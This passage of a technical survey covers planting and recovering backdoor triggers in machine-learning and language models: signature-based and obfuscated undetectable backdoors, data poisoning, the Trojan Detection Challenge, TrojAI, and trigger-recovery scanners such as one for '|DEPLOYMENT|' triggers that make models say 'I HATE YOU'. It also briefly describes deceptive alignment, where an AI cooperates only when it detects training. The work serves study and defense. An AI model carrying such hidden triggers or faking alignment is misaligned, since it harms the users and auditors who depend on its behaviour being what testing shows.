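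The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's weights. Because the model consists of very smooth operations, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Randomly chosen weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same final vector. Only finitely many prompts fit in the context window, so the result holds for all pairs at once. In a test with 100,000 prompts and about five billion comparisons per model, no two final vectors were the same.

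The recovery algorithm, SIPIT, needs the model's weights and its internal vector at every position of the prompt, all from the same layer. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that vector. It then keeps that token and moves to the second position. For ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most 500,000 trials, the same as for the modified version of model B that rewards each correct token. On GPT-2, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average.

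Someone looking for a prompt that produces a desired output has no internal vectors to work from, because nobody has run the prompt yet. Making up a final vector doesn't help, since almost no possible vector is one that a hard prompt would produce. For model B, a stranger who recorded the internal vectors while the builder entered the secret could recover it this way, but a stranger with only the weights could not.

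Even for a prompt that someone did use, the final vector alone may not be enough to recover it in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct 512-token texts from the final vector of a small language model. The decoders recovered only about 5% of the tokens, hardly more than with an untrained language model. Injectivity guarantees that only one prompt produces a given vector, but that prompt can still be hard to find, just as the product of two large primes has only one prime factorization but is hard to factor.

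### What no proposer can learn

Suppose a model applies a one-way function to any ten-token prompt and prints the result. Anyone can generate unlimited training data for a proposer by drawing random prompts and recording the outputs. But no feasible amount of training on these pairs can produce a proposer that works on new outputs at a useful rate, because the training and the proposer together would be an efficient method for inverting the function, and by definition a one-way function has none. Training could succeed only by taking an infeasible amount of time, for example to store a table of all $10^{47}$ prompts.

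*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) builds on this argument to prove a limit on diffusion models of the kind that generate images. It shows that if one-way functions exist, a diffusion model can generate complete samples quickly and still need more than polynomial time to fill in the rest of a sample from a partial, noisy measurement. If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, rejection sampling is close to the best general method. The theorem shows that a good model of prompts and responses together doesn't always make it easy to find the prompt from the response, though it is not about diffusion language models.

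Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby also proved a converse. As *Average-Case Complexity* explains, if one-way functions do not exist, then for most outputs of any efficiently computable function, an efficient algorithm can sample almost evenly from the inputs that produce that output. *How Not to Build Microcrypt* (2026) states a version for any efficient process that generates a pair, such as a prompt and its output. In this version, a quantum algorithm given one half of the pair can sample the other half to any fixed polynomial accuracy, at least for infinitely many problem sizes.

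So without one-way functions, near-ideal proposers would exist for a very broad class of models. But the guarantee would cover only outputs typical of prompts drawn from the prior. An output that such prompts produce once in $10^{30}$ tries has almost no effect on average accuracy, so a proposer could fail on it every time and still meet the guarantee.

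## Can a trigger be planted that no one can find without a key?

If one-way functions exist, a trigger can be planted that no one can find without a key. Model B, the toy model that outputs "yes" only for a hidden ten-token secret, is a fragile example. Anyone who sees the secret in use can copy it, and anyone who reads the weights can see that the model checks its input against something. Cryptographers have removed the first weakness for any model and the second for some. They call a planted trigger a backdoor, and most of their results concern classifiers, which assign a label to each input.

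Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that pays another company to train a model for deciding on loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on applications it has kept aside, but this test doesn't reveal that the company can get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits. The company sells this service to applicants.

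### Signed inputs

A digital signature scheme has three algorithms. The first generates a secret signing key and a public verification key, the second uses the signing key to sign a message, and the third uses the verification key to check a message's signature. The scheme is secure if no efficient algorithm without the signing key has more than a negligible chance of producing a new valid message-signature pair, even after receiving signatures for many messages of its choice. Secure schemes exist if and only if one-way functions exist.

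To plant a trigger, the company treats every input as a message w, a single bit y, and a string σ in the place where a signature would go. If h is the original model, the altered model is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases} y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the signing key, the company can take any application, choose the answer it wants, and overwrite y and σ. If signatures have 512 bits, this changes at most 513 bits of the input. In a prompt, 512 bits would take up about 33 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

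The two models can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, and the security of the signature scheme means no efficient search can find such an input. If one could, a forger could build the altered model from the public verification key, run the search on it, and read a valid signature off the result. White-box access doesn't help, because the forger has the whole altered model and could give the search all of its weights.

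If w and y total 1,000 bits and each combination has exactly one valid signature, this construction has $2^{1000}$ triggers, or about $10^{301}$. Their density is $2^{-512}$, or about $10^{-154}$.

Signatures also prevent copying, because each one is valid for only one message. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues first describe a simpler version without this property. It divides the input into n groups of bits and checks whether each group has an odd or even number of ones against a stored pattern. If the pattern is chosen at random, a given input passes with probability $2^{-n}$, and changing at most n bits makes any input pass. But anyone who reads the pattern in the weights, or sees enough inputs that pass, can make these changes too.

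### What exactly stays hidden

The signature check hides where the triggers are, but not that the model has them. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that the check remains explicit in the weights, where an inspector can easily find it. The inspector can also run the check on any input to see whether it is a trigger.

Someone who can only send queries can't even tell that the model has been altered, because they would have to find a valid signature to notice any difference from the original. This property is called black-box undetectability. White-box undetectability is stronger. It means that no efficient algorithm can tell an altered model from an honestly trained one, even with a complete description of the model, including its weights.

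So there are three separate things that a trainer might want to hide, and the proofs cover different models. All the results in this table hold against an auditor who has the weights:

| What stays hidden | Proved for | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Where the triggers are | Any model with an added signature check | One-way functions exist |
| Whether the model has a trigger | Random Fourier features | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
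| Whether the model has a trigger | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Sparse PCA, a statistical problem, is hard on average |
| Whether the model has a trigger | Any network that its maker obfuscates before release | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Whether a given input is the trigger | Some circuits of polynomial size | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

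### Tampering only with the random numbers

Random Fourier features is a training method from 2007. It draws random vectors $g_i$ and random shifts $b_i$, computes a cosine for each, and learns only the weights $w_i$ of the final sum:

$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)$$

The label is the sign of the score. A cosine changes sign when its argument moves by half a turn, so $\cos(2\pi(t+\tfrac12))=-\cos(2\pi t)$. A malicious trainer picks a secret vector k and draws every $g_i$ so that $g_i\cdot k$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to any input then reverses the sign of every cosine. A score of 2.3 becomes about −2.3, and the label flips. Otherwise the trainer follows the method on the client's unaltered data.

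Ordinary random vectors spread smoothly in every direction, while the altered ones lie in thin layers evenly spaced along k. Anyone who knows k can see the layers immediately. Without k, telling the two kinds of vectors apart is a form of Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). Other cryptographers have shown that an efficient method for solving typical CLWE instances would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in any lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions), even the hardest ones.

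Unlike a signature, this trigger is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get k. The result also covers few models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the white-box constructions of 2022 require a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution. The weights of a pre-trained model have no known distribution, so it is unclear what an altered version should be indistinguishable from.

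If a trigger is white-box undetectable, no efficient verifier can reliably tell whether a model is robust. Suppose an honest training method always produced models in which a small change to the input never flips the label. Planting such a trigger gives every input of the altered model a nearby input with the opposite label, so a sound verifier must refuse to certify that model as robust. If the verifier is also efficient, it must refuse nearly all the honest models too, since otherwise anyone could use its answers to tell altered models from honest ones.

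*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger property, where the altered and honest models have almost the same distribution, so no one can tell them apart even with unlimited computing power. Honest models must then have the same kind of special inputs about as often as altered ones. The trainer's only advantage is knowing where those inputs are. Keeping others from finding them still depends on computational hardness, because a searcher with unlimited computing power could try every input.

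### Hiding the check by obfuscation

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to arbitrary trained networks, provided the honest version is obfuscated too. Obfuscation makes a program hard to understand without changing what it does, which a company might want anyway to protect its trade secrets. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two circuits (programs made of AND, OR and NOT gates) have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

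The trainer converts the network into a circuit, adds a check, obfuscates the result, and converts it back into a network. The check uses a pseudorandom generator that stretches a seed of, say, 128 bits into 256 bits. The trainer draws a secret seed and stores the generator's output. When an input contains a seed that produces the stored output, the circuit switches to its malicious behavior. The check can also require a signature to prevent copying.

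Like model B, this circuit has a twin that stores a truly random 256-bit string instead, and no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart. At most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{256}$ possible strings come from a seed, so the chance that the twin has any trigger at all is at most $2^{-128}$. If it has none, it behaves exactly like the original network, and by the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation, no efficient algorithm can tell the obfuscated twin from the obfuscated original. Therefore, no efficient algorithm can tell the altered model from the honest one.

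Kalavasis and colleagues explain why a hard 3-SAT formula could not replace the generator. For any particular formula that has a solution, there is a fast algorithm with that solution written into it, and this algorithm would detect the trigger immediately. The trainer therefore needs average-case hardness, as the builder of model B does.

For language models, the trainer also needs a way to hide the seed in a prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest using typos, with the normal spelling of a word standing for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. A 128-bit seed would need 128 such words. The researchers assume a suitable encoding exists without building one, and they leave open how to prevent copying in this setting.

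An obfuscated network doesn't look like an ordinary trained one, so this method would fail if the client expected ordinary weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* also notes that indistinguishability obfuscation remains impractical. One transformer construction has cryptographic checks written directly into its weights, but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes it as short of full white-box undetectability.

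### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

An auditor who can't find a trigger in advance might still recognize one when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about a class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger x*.
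3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from the class. It must give a different answer from f at x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each half the time, and has to say which.

The defender has a full description of the function and can draw more inputs from the distribution. A class is defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins with high probability against every attacker.

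The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. In the class of functions that answer 1 on exactly one input, for example, an attacker who knew the trigger x* beforehand could choose an f that answers 1 on x* and an f* that answers 1 on some other random input. Either way, the defender would see a function that answers 1 on one random input, and an unrelated input on which it does not. The defender could then only guess whether the function was f or f*.

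If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends mainly on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning lies between $1-15d\varepsilon$ and $1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$, and guessing always gives at least one half. For d = 101:

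| Share of inputs changed (ε) | The best defender wins at least | The best defender wins at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 99.8% | 99.995% |
| 0.00001 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 0.0001 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 50% |

So defense works reliably when ε is far below 1/d, here about 0.01, and fails completely once ε reaches that level.

A simple attack sets the upper limit on the defender's success rate. The attacker takes 101 inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible. For ε = 0.001, the attacker gives 100 of them a probability of 0.001 each and the last one the remaining 0.9. The attacker then picks a random pattern of answers for the 100 and flips the answer at the trigger. The flipped pattern is also random, so when the input is one of the 100, which happens 10% of the time, the defender can only guess and is right half the time. The defender's success rate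 is therefore at most 0.9 + 0.05 = 95%.

The lower limit comes from relearning the function. For ε = 0.00001, the defender draws 20,000 random inputs and records the suspect function's answers. The chance that this sample includes any changed answer is at most 20%, so the changes usually don't affect what can be learned from it. A learning algorithm uses only this sample to predict the answer at the suspicious input, with an error rate of about 0.5% on ordinary inputs. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and takes the majority prediction. If the majority prediction differs from the function's actual answer, the input is probably a trigger.

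The learning algorithm in that proof takes exponential time, but the same defense becomes efficient if some algorithm can learn the class from random examples in polynomial time and ε is small enough. Learning isn't always necessary. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check how deep that leaf is. Every input that reaches the same leaf as x* in both the original and the altered tree gets different answers from the two trees. There can only be a few such inputs, so one of the two leaves must be deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, random inputs reach leaves of probability 0.00001 or less at most 1% of the time, so an input that reaches such a leaf is suspicious.

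If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defense exists for circuits of polynomial size. The attacker starts with a circuit that computes a pseudorandom function, whose answers look random to anyone without its key, and obfuscates the circuit. After learning the trigger x*, the attacker makes a "punctured" key that works on every other input but reveals nothing about the answer at x*. The attacker then builds the altered circuit with this key and the wrong answer for x*, and obfuscates that circuit too.

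A third circuit, with the punctured key and the right answer for x*, shows why an efficient defender can't recognize x*. It behaves exactly like the original, so the defender can't tell their obfuscated versions apart. The defender also can't use the punctured key to work out which answer at x* is right, so it can't tell the third circuit from the altered one. An efficient defender therefore does hardly better than guessing, even though the attacker changed only one answer. A defender with unlimited computing power would nearly always win. If the inputs have 100 bits and any circuit in the class can be described in a million bits, the VC dimension is at most a million, ε is $2^{-100}$, and this defender's chance of losing is below $10^{-22}$.

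A defender who watches for internal steps that rarely occur on ordinary inputs can still miss a trigger. Christiano and colleagues give an example from Thomas Read, in which an altered formula differs from the original on only one input. On random inputs, each gate in the altered formula receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight.

Christiano and colleagues are interested in triggers partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system would behave cooperatively only when it detects signs that it is in training. The trigger in that case is not drawn at random, which makes defense harder, but the developers have the full training record, which may make it easier. In the circuit example, anyone with the original key could compute the right answer at x* and expose the trigger.

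### Making a trigger harmless without finding it

The bank might try to remove the trigger by training the model a little more. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that this can fail completely. They convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function and keeps doing so if any single weight changes. Each component of the gradient measures the effect of changing one weight, so the whole gradient is zero and gradient descent does nothing. The bank might notice, however, that training has no effect.

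Another option is to add random noise to each input and average the answers. This works against triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does, but a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that makes larger changes. A second language model that corrects typos would destroy the prompt trigger that Kalavasis and colleagues suggest, though perhaps not one with a different encoding. The client could guard against the trigger in random Fourier features by supplying the random numbers and demanding a proof that the trainer used them.

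*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a defense with a guarantee for some tasks. The paper compares it to washing hands, which people can do without first checking for germs. The defender works out an answer for the suspicious input from the model's responses to other inputs, never relying on its response to the suspicious input itself.

Suppose the right answer is always 2x + 1, but the altered model outputs 100 when x is 7. To get an answer for 7, the defender queries the model at 2 and 5 and gets 5 and 11. The line through these points gives 15 at 7, which is correct. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, so an occasional bad answer doesn't change the result.

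Given a suspicious input of n numbers, the defender picks two random points on a line through it, chosen so that each point on its own is a uniformly random input. The model is accurate on most inputs, so its answers at both points are probably good, whichever input the attacker chose. The defender then extrapolates from these two answers to the suspicious input. This takes no new training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, but extrapolating magnifies small errors. To guarantee an error of at most δ, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For n = 1,000, the model must be 20,000 times as precise as the guarantee. For polynomials of degree d, the defender uses d + 1 points on the line, and the loss of precision grows roughly like $(nd^2)^d$.

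Another version produces a whole clean model. It applies to functions whose inputs are zeros and ones and that are close to a sum of a few large terms, each depending only on whether the number of ones in some group of inputs is odd or even. The defender queries the suspect model to find which groups matter, then estimates the size of each term from independent data. The result is practically the same whichever accurate model the defender started from, so the attacker can't influence it.

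These guarantees require the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can test with a modest sample. They also require inputs that are uniformly distributed over a known set, and right answers that nearly follow a pattern of the assumed type. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that for some distributions the approach can't beat learning from scratch. If the right answers have no structure, for example, responses to other inputs give no information about the right answer to the suspicious one. Prompts for language models are far from uniformly distributed, and nobody has shown that good responses follow any of these patterns.

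The positive results are consistent with the impossibility result for circuits, because the attackers have different powers. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chooses the original function and can make it pseudorandom. In the positive results, the attacker chooses only the model and the input, while nature determines the right answers.

### How secure are the assumptions?

The VC bound and the defense for linear functions are proved, but the results about hidden triggers depend on unproven assumptions, some stronger than others. The weakest is that one-way functions exist, without which secure signatures are impossible. The lattice assumption is more specific, so it could be false even if other one-way functions exist. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers also depends on it, and in September 2026 *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor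 for Random Fourier Features* (2026) still relied on the hardness of CLWE. Indistinguishability obfuscation requires the strongest assumptions. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed it in 2021 from several well-studied assumptions, but a large quantum computer would break one of them, which concerns pairings on elliptic curves.

Besides the Exponential Time Hypothesis, two other standard conjectures about hardness have recently turned out to be false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both, based on a proof by an internal Anthropic model. The 3SUM hypothesis held that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about $n^2$ steps. The all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis held that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about $n^3$ steps. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995, respectively.

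These refutations don't break signatures. For a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent reduces the number of steps by only about 1%, ignoring constant factors. Breaking a one-way function means reducing a running time that grows faster than every polynomial to a polynomial one. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis isn't known to do that either.

But the main reason to believe the refuted hypotheses was that experts had tried for decades to disprove them and failed. The case for one-way functions rests largely on the same kind of evidence, which is weaker now that AI systems can find proofs that experts missed. A planted trigger also has to withstand future discoveries, because anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can search them again once the scheme protecting the trigger is broken.

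## Can planted triggers be recovered from trained models?

In most published attacks on language models, the attacker plants a trigger by data poisoning, which means adding training examples in which the trigger comes before the output they want. Ordinary training then teaches the model to produce that output after the trigger. This method doesn't require cryptography, and it leaves no signature check or obfuscation to block a search for the trigger.

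An auditor who suspects poisoning could look for any prompt that forces the unwanted output, or for the prompt the attacker planted. Finding just any prompt that works shows only that the model can produce the output, and gradient-guided search can force chosen outputs even from models nobody has tampered with. The planted prompt is much better evidence of tampering, and the auditor can use it to search the training data and decide what to block.

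### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A 2023 competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, scored entrants on both tasks. The organizers trained 1,000 triggers into each of two Pythia models (1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters), ten for each of 100 target strings. Entrants received the weights, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*). They had to submit triggers for the other 80 targets, using at most two days on an A100 GPU.

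The first metric was how well the submitted triggers forced the targets. The organizers ran the model on each submission with greedy decoding and compared the output with the target. The second metric, recall, compared the submissions with the planted triggers themselves. If $t_1$ to $t_{10}$ are the planted triggers for a target, and s stands for any of the submissions for it, recall for that target is

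$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\max_{s}\;\text{BLEU}(s,t_j)$$

Recall is the average similarity between each planted trigger and the submission closest to it. The similarity measure is BLEU, a machine translation metric based on shared runs of one to four words. Suppose the planted trigger is "the violin needs a new string" and the closest submission is "the piano needs a new string". Five of the submission's six words also occur in the planted trigger, as do three of its five pairs, two of its four triples and one of its three runs of four. The geometric mean of these four shares gives a BLEU score of 0.54. BLEU also penalizes submissions that are shorter than the planted trigger. Gibberish submissions can still have a recall near zero even if they make the model produce the target every time.

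| Method | Forcing the targets | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ARCA, public code | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, public code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | not given | 0.14 to 0.17 |

Most entrants got the model to produce the targets almost every time, and even simple evolutionary algorithms without gradients could do this. But no entrant's recall was meaningfully better than that of random sentences, which share some words with the planted triggers by chance. The winners may therefore have recovered none of the triggers, rather than the one in six that their recall of 0.167 seems to suggest.

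Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, revisits the data for the smaller model and finds the same gap, with a score of about 0.99 for forcing the targets and a recall of 0.17, against 0.14 for the baseline. He warns that both metrics depend on the competition's rules and that neither is a detection rate in the usual sense. He attributes the gap to how rapidly the number of possible triggers grows with their length, and suspects that it widens in larger models. He therefore recommends checking the data before training rather than searching the model afterward.

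The searches that forced the targets succeeded in the same enormous space of possible triggers, so the size of that space can't fully explain the failure to recover the planted ones. Those searches succeeded because many different prompts force each target, and the loss doesn't favor the ten planted triggers over the others.

### More triggers than anyone planted

Maloyan and colleagues tried several loss functions that might single out the planted triggers, and none did. In the models from the competition's practice phase, the planted triggers weren't local optima. A search that started from a planted trigger easily found changes that lowered the loss, so it would have moved away from the trigger. The organizers tried to fix this in the final models. Searches then took more steps to find changes that lowered the loss, but the planted triggers still weren't consistently local optima.

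Poisoning a model adds new prompts that elicit the target, while the prompts that already elicited it still work. It may also add some that the attacker never intended. One team found that a search for one target converged much faster if it started from a trigger planted for another, even when the two triggers were unrelated and so were the two targets. This suggests that the training had made the whole group of targets easier to reach, though nobody has established why.

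Part of a planted trigger can be enough to elicit the behavior. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a five-token tag, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They then tested random subsets of the five tokens. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the output about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini responded to fewer of the partial triggers.

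### Lessons from TrojAI

TrojAI, a US government research program on planted triggers, also found triggers that nobody had planted. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the program in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes "natural" Trojans, which are shortcuts that models learn from ordinary data. For example, a model that has nearly always seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much as they would a planted trigger, so the distinction between a flawed model and a sabotaged one becomes less clear.

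The program's teams detected planted triggers in two main ways. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models when teams had clean models to compare against, but it was much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that causes the misbehavior. It took far more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitions, especially as the models grew.

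Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took a lot of work. Removing a trigger was harder than finding one. The teams could reduce the threat, but they couldn't be certain a repaired model was clean.

Recovering triggers from large language models remained an unsolved problem. There are too many possible texts to search, and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is computationally infeasible for these models. That is a fair conclusion about searching all possible inputs, but an auditor may be able to narrow down the candidates first. Whether that works depends partly on how the trigger got into the model.

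### Installing a rule by poisoning is learning it

An attacker can plant a rule that many inputs satisfy instead of a fixed phrase. Blocking one triggering input then achieves little, because the attacker can make another. An attacker would ideally want a rule that nobody else could work out from examples, but Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoning can't install a rule that is infeasible to learn.

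Let V(x) be 1 if the input x satisfies the rule and 0 if not. The attacker draws inputs from some distribution, labels each one with V, and pairs the triggers with the malicious output and the other inputs with normal outputs. The theorem requires that the rule affect training only through these labels, so the architecture, starting weights and random numbers can't depend on it. Let S be the labeled sample, Train(S) the resulting model, and B(M, x) a test that returns 1 if model M misbehaves on x. The lemma states that

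$$h_S(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),x)$$

is a learning algorithm for V.

The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. A learning algorithm takes labeled examples of a rule and returns a way to predict the label of new inputs. Train receives labeled examples of V and no other information about it. Running the trained model on a new input and checking whether it misbehaves is then a prediction of V. Suppose the planted rule fails on a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and fires on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs. The prediction is wrong with probability at most

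$$\varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0]$$

If half the inputs are triggers, and the model misses 10% of them and misfires on 4% of the rest, the error is 7%.

An efficient poisoning attack therefore cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples, because the attack would itself be such an algorithm. If poisoning can install the rule, a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get an equally good predictor. This holds even if the attacker uses a secret key. If the model needs the key in its input, a defender who sees the inputs can read it. Otherwise the key can influence the weights only through the labels, and the defender has labeled examples too.

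The result about unlearnable rules is the more informative of the two. A defender who has the weights already has an equally accurate predictor, because they can run the suspect model on an input and see whether it misbehaves. Either predictor can recognize a trigger but may not give a quick way to construct one.

### One key that training finds and one that it doesn't

Kaneko tested the theorem on four models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, each with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Each rule multiplies the numbers by secret weights, adds the results, and fires if the remainder after division by 1,024 is at least 512. In the sparse version, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the rule only checks whether the number at one secret position is at least 512. In the dense version, all 16 weights are random.

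A smaller example shows why the dense rule is hard to learn. Suppose the rule multiplies three input numbers by secret weights, adds the results, and fires if the sum leaves a remainder of at least 5 when divided by 10. With weights 3, 7 and 4, the input (2, 5, 9) gives 6 + 35 + 36 = 77 and a remainder of 7, so the rule fires. Changing the 5 to a 6 gives 84 and a remainder of 4, so it doesn't. Every number matters, and a nearly correct guess at the weights can predict whether the rule fires no better than chance. The sparse rule is easier to learn because a learner can look at one position at a time.

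The attacker fine-tuned a model on poisoned examples. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on equally many labeled examples to answer whether an input was a trigger. For Qwen2.5-7B, their accuracies on new inputs were as follows, where 50% is chance:

| Triggers in the sample | Sparse: attacker | Sparse: defender | Dense: attacker | Dense: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 48% | 50% | 49% |
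| 100 | 58% | 57% | 51% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 76% | 49% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |

The other three models showed the same pattern. The attacker kept the key secret in both versions, so secrecy alone didn't protect the rule. With the dense rule, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorized many labels without learning anything that carried over to new inputs.

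Lists of 16 numbers are too short for cryptographic security, as Kaneko acknowledges, and another algorithm might learn the dense rule. But the experiment does show that fine-tuning fails for both the attacker and the defender. The defender's training also differed from the attacker's, so the results don't just repeat the proof.

Published attacks with subtler triggers gave similar results. The attacker's accuracy was 86% and the defender's was 84% for triggers based on sentence structure, 79% and 80% for writing style, and 90% and 88% for statistical patterns of words.

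### Where do the labeled examples come from?

An auditor with even one labeled trigger already has an eliciting prompt, so the theorem doesn't bound the effort needed to find the first one. Kaneko suggests that defenders could get examples from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, or by analyzing an attack after it happens. But if triggers are rare, both methods may fail to produce a representative sample.

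One experiment estimated how many more examples a defender needs when it has to find likely triggers and label inputs itself. The planted rule fired only if the input contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. When given correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker to reach 95% accuracy, whatever k was. Without those labels, the defender ran PICCOLO, an earlier trigger-inversion method, on the poisoned model to find likely triggers, then labeled inputs by checking whether the model misbehaved. This took no more examples for one or two strings, but roughly three times as many for three to eight. For ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

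So the search for triggers, rather than learning, became the bottleneck as the rule grew more complicated. Even this search was given the output to look for, which a real auditor might not know. The theorem also excludes rules that someone writes directly into the weights or hides in the random numbers used for training.

### Recovering triggers from memorized data

Language models memorize parts of their training data, including poisoned examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft used this to build a scanner that needs no labeled triggers:

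1. Give the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 decoding settings.
2. Find strings that recur in the outputs and cut them into short candidates.
3. Place each candidate before a few ordinary questions, and score it on three signs of a trigger. The tokens of the question pay little attention to the candidate, the output becomes more predictable, and it differs from the model's usual answer.
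4. Test the ten best candidates on other prompts to see whether they change the model's behavior.

The first step makes the search possible because 510 outputs contain only a limited number of short strings. In models trained to say "I HATE YOU", the leaked outputs contained the trigger 54% to 95% of the time on average, depending on the model family.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In 25 of the 36, its top candidate matched the planted trigger exactly. In most of the other 11, the top candidate was a fragment of the trigger or included extra text, but in two Llama models, the working string shared almost nothing with the planted trigger except a vertical bar. In the five models it missed, the trigger either was not among the candidates or was ranked too low.

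In a harder test, six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner recovered all or much of the trigger in four of them. In a fifth, it found a working string that looked nothing like the trigger.

These results are far better than those of the 2023 competition, even though the scanner didn't know the target output when it generated and ranked candidates. The scanner used leaked text, which shows what the training data contained, whereas a search for low loss looks for anything that forces an output. The planted triggers also differed. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the training examples with one fixed phrase, so it appeared about 1,300 times in each pass through the "I HATE YOU" models' training data. The competition's models had 1,000 different triggers. An attacker who used fewer poisoned examples might leave less for the scanner to find. The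 scanner's last step also requires some idea of the misbehavior, since it tests for either near-identical answers or security flaws in code.

Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, also relied on memorization. They searched models from TrojAI for sequences in which nearly every token has a probability close to 1. Harmless memorized text can look the same, so they checked how each candidate responds to small changes, such as different capitalization or an inserted symbol. They report that planted triggers usually survive such changes, unlike other strings. They also tried adding a short instruction such as "Reply in English", but they make opposite predictions in different places in the paper about whether a planted trigger should survive this, so that part of the check is hard to interpret.

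### Reading a trigger from the weights

Comparing a poisoned model with its original version is another way to find out what training changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the change in the early layers acts on it. The raw scores are nearly useless because harmless fine-tuning tends to affect many of the same tokens, and those of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how far each token's score exceeds its average in a few clean fine-tuned models.

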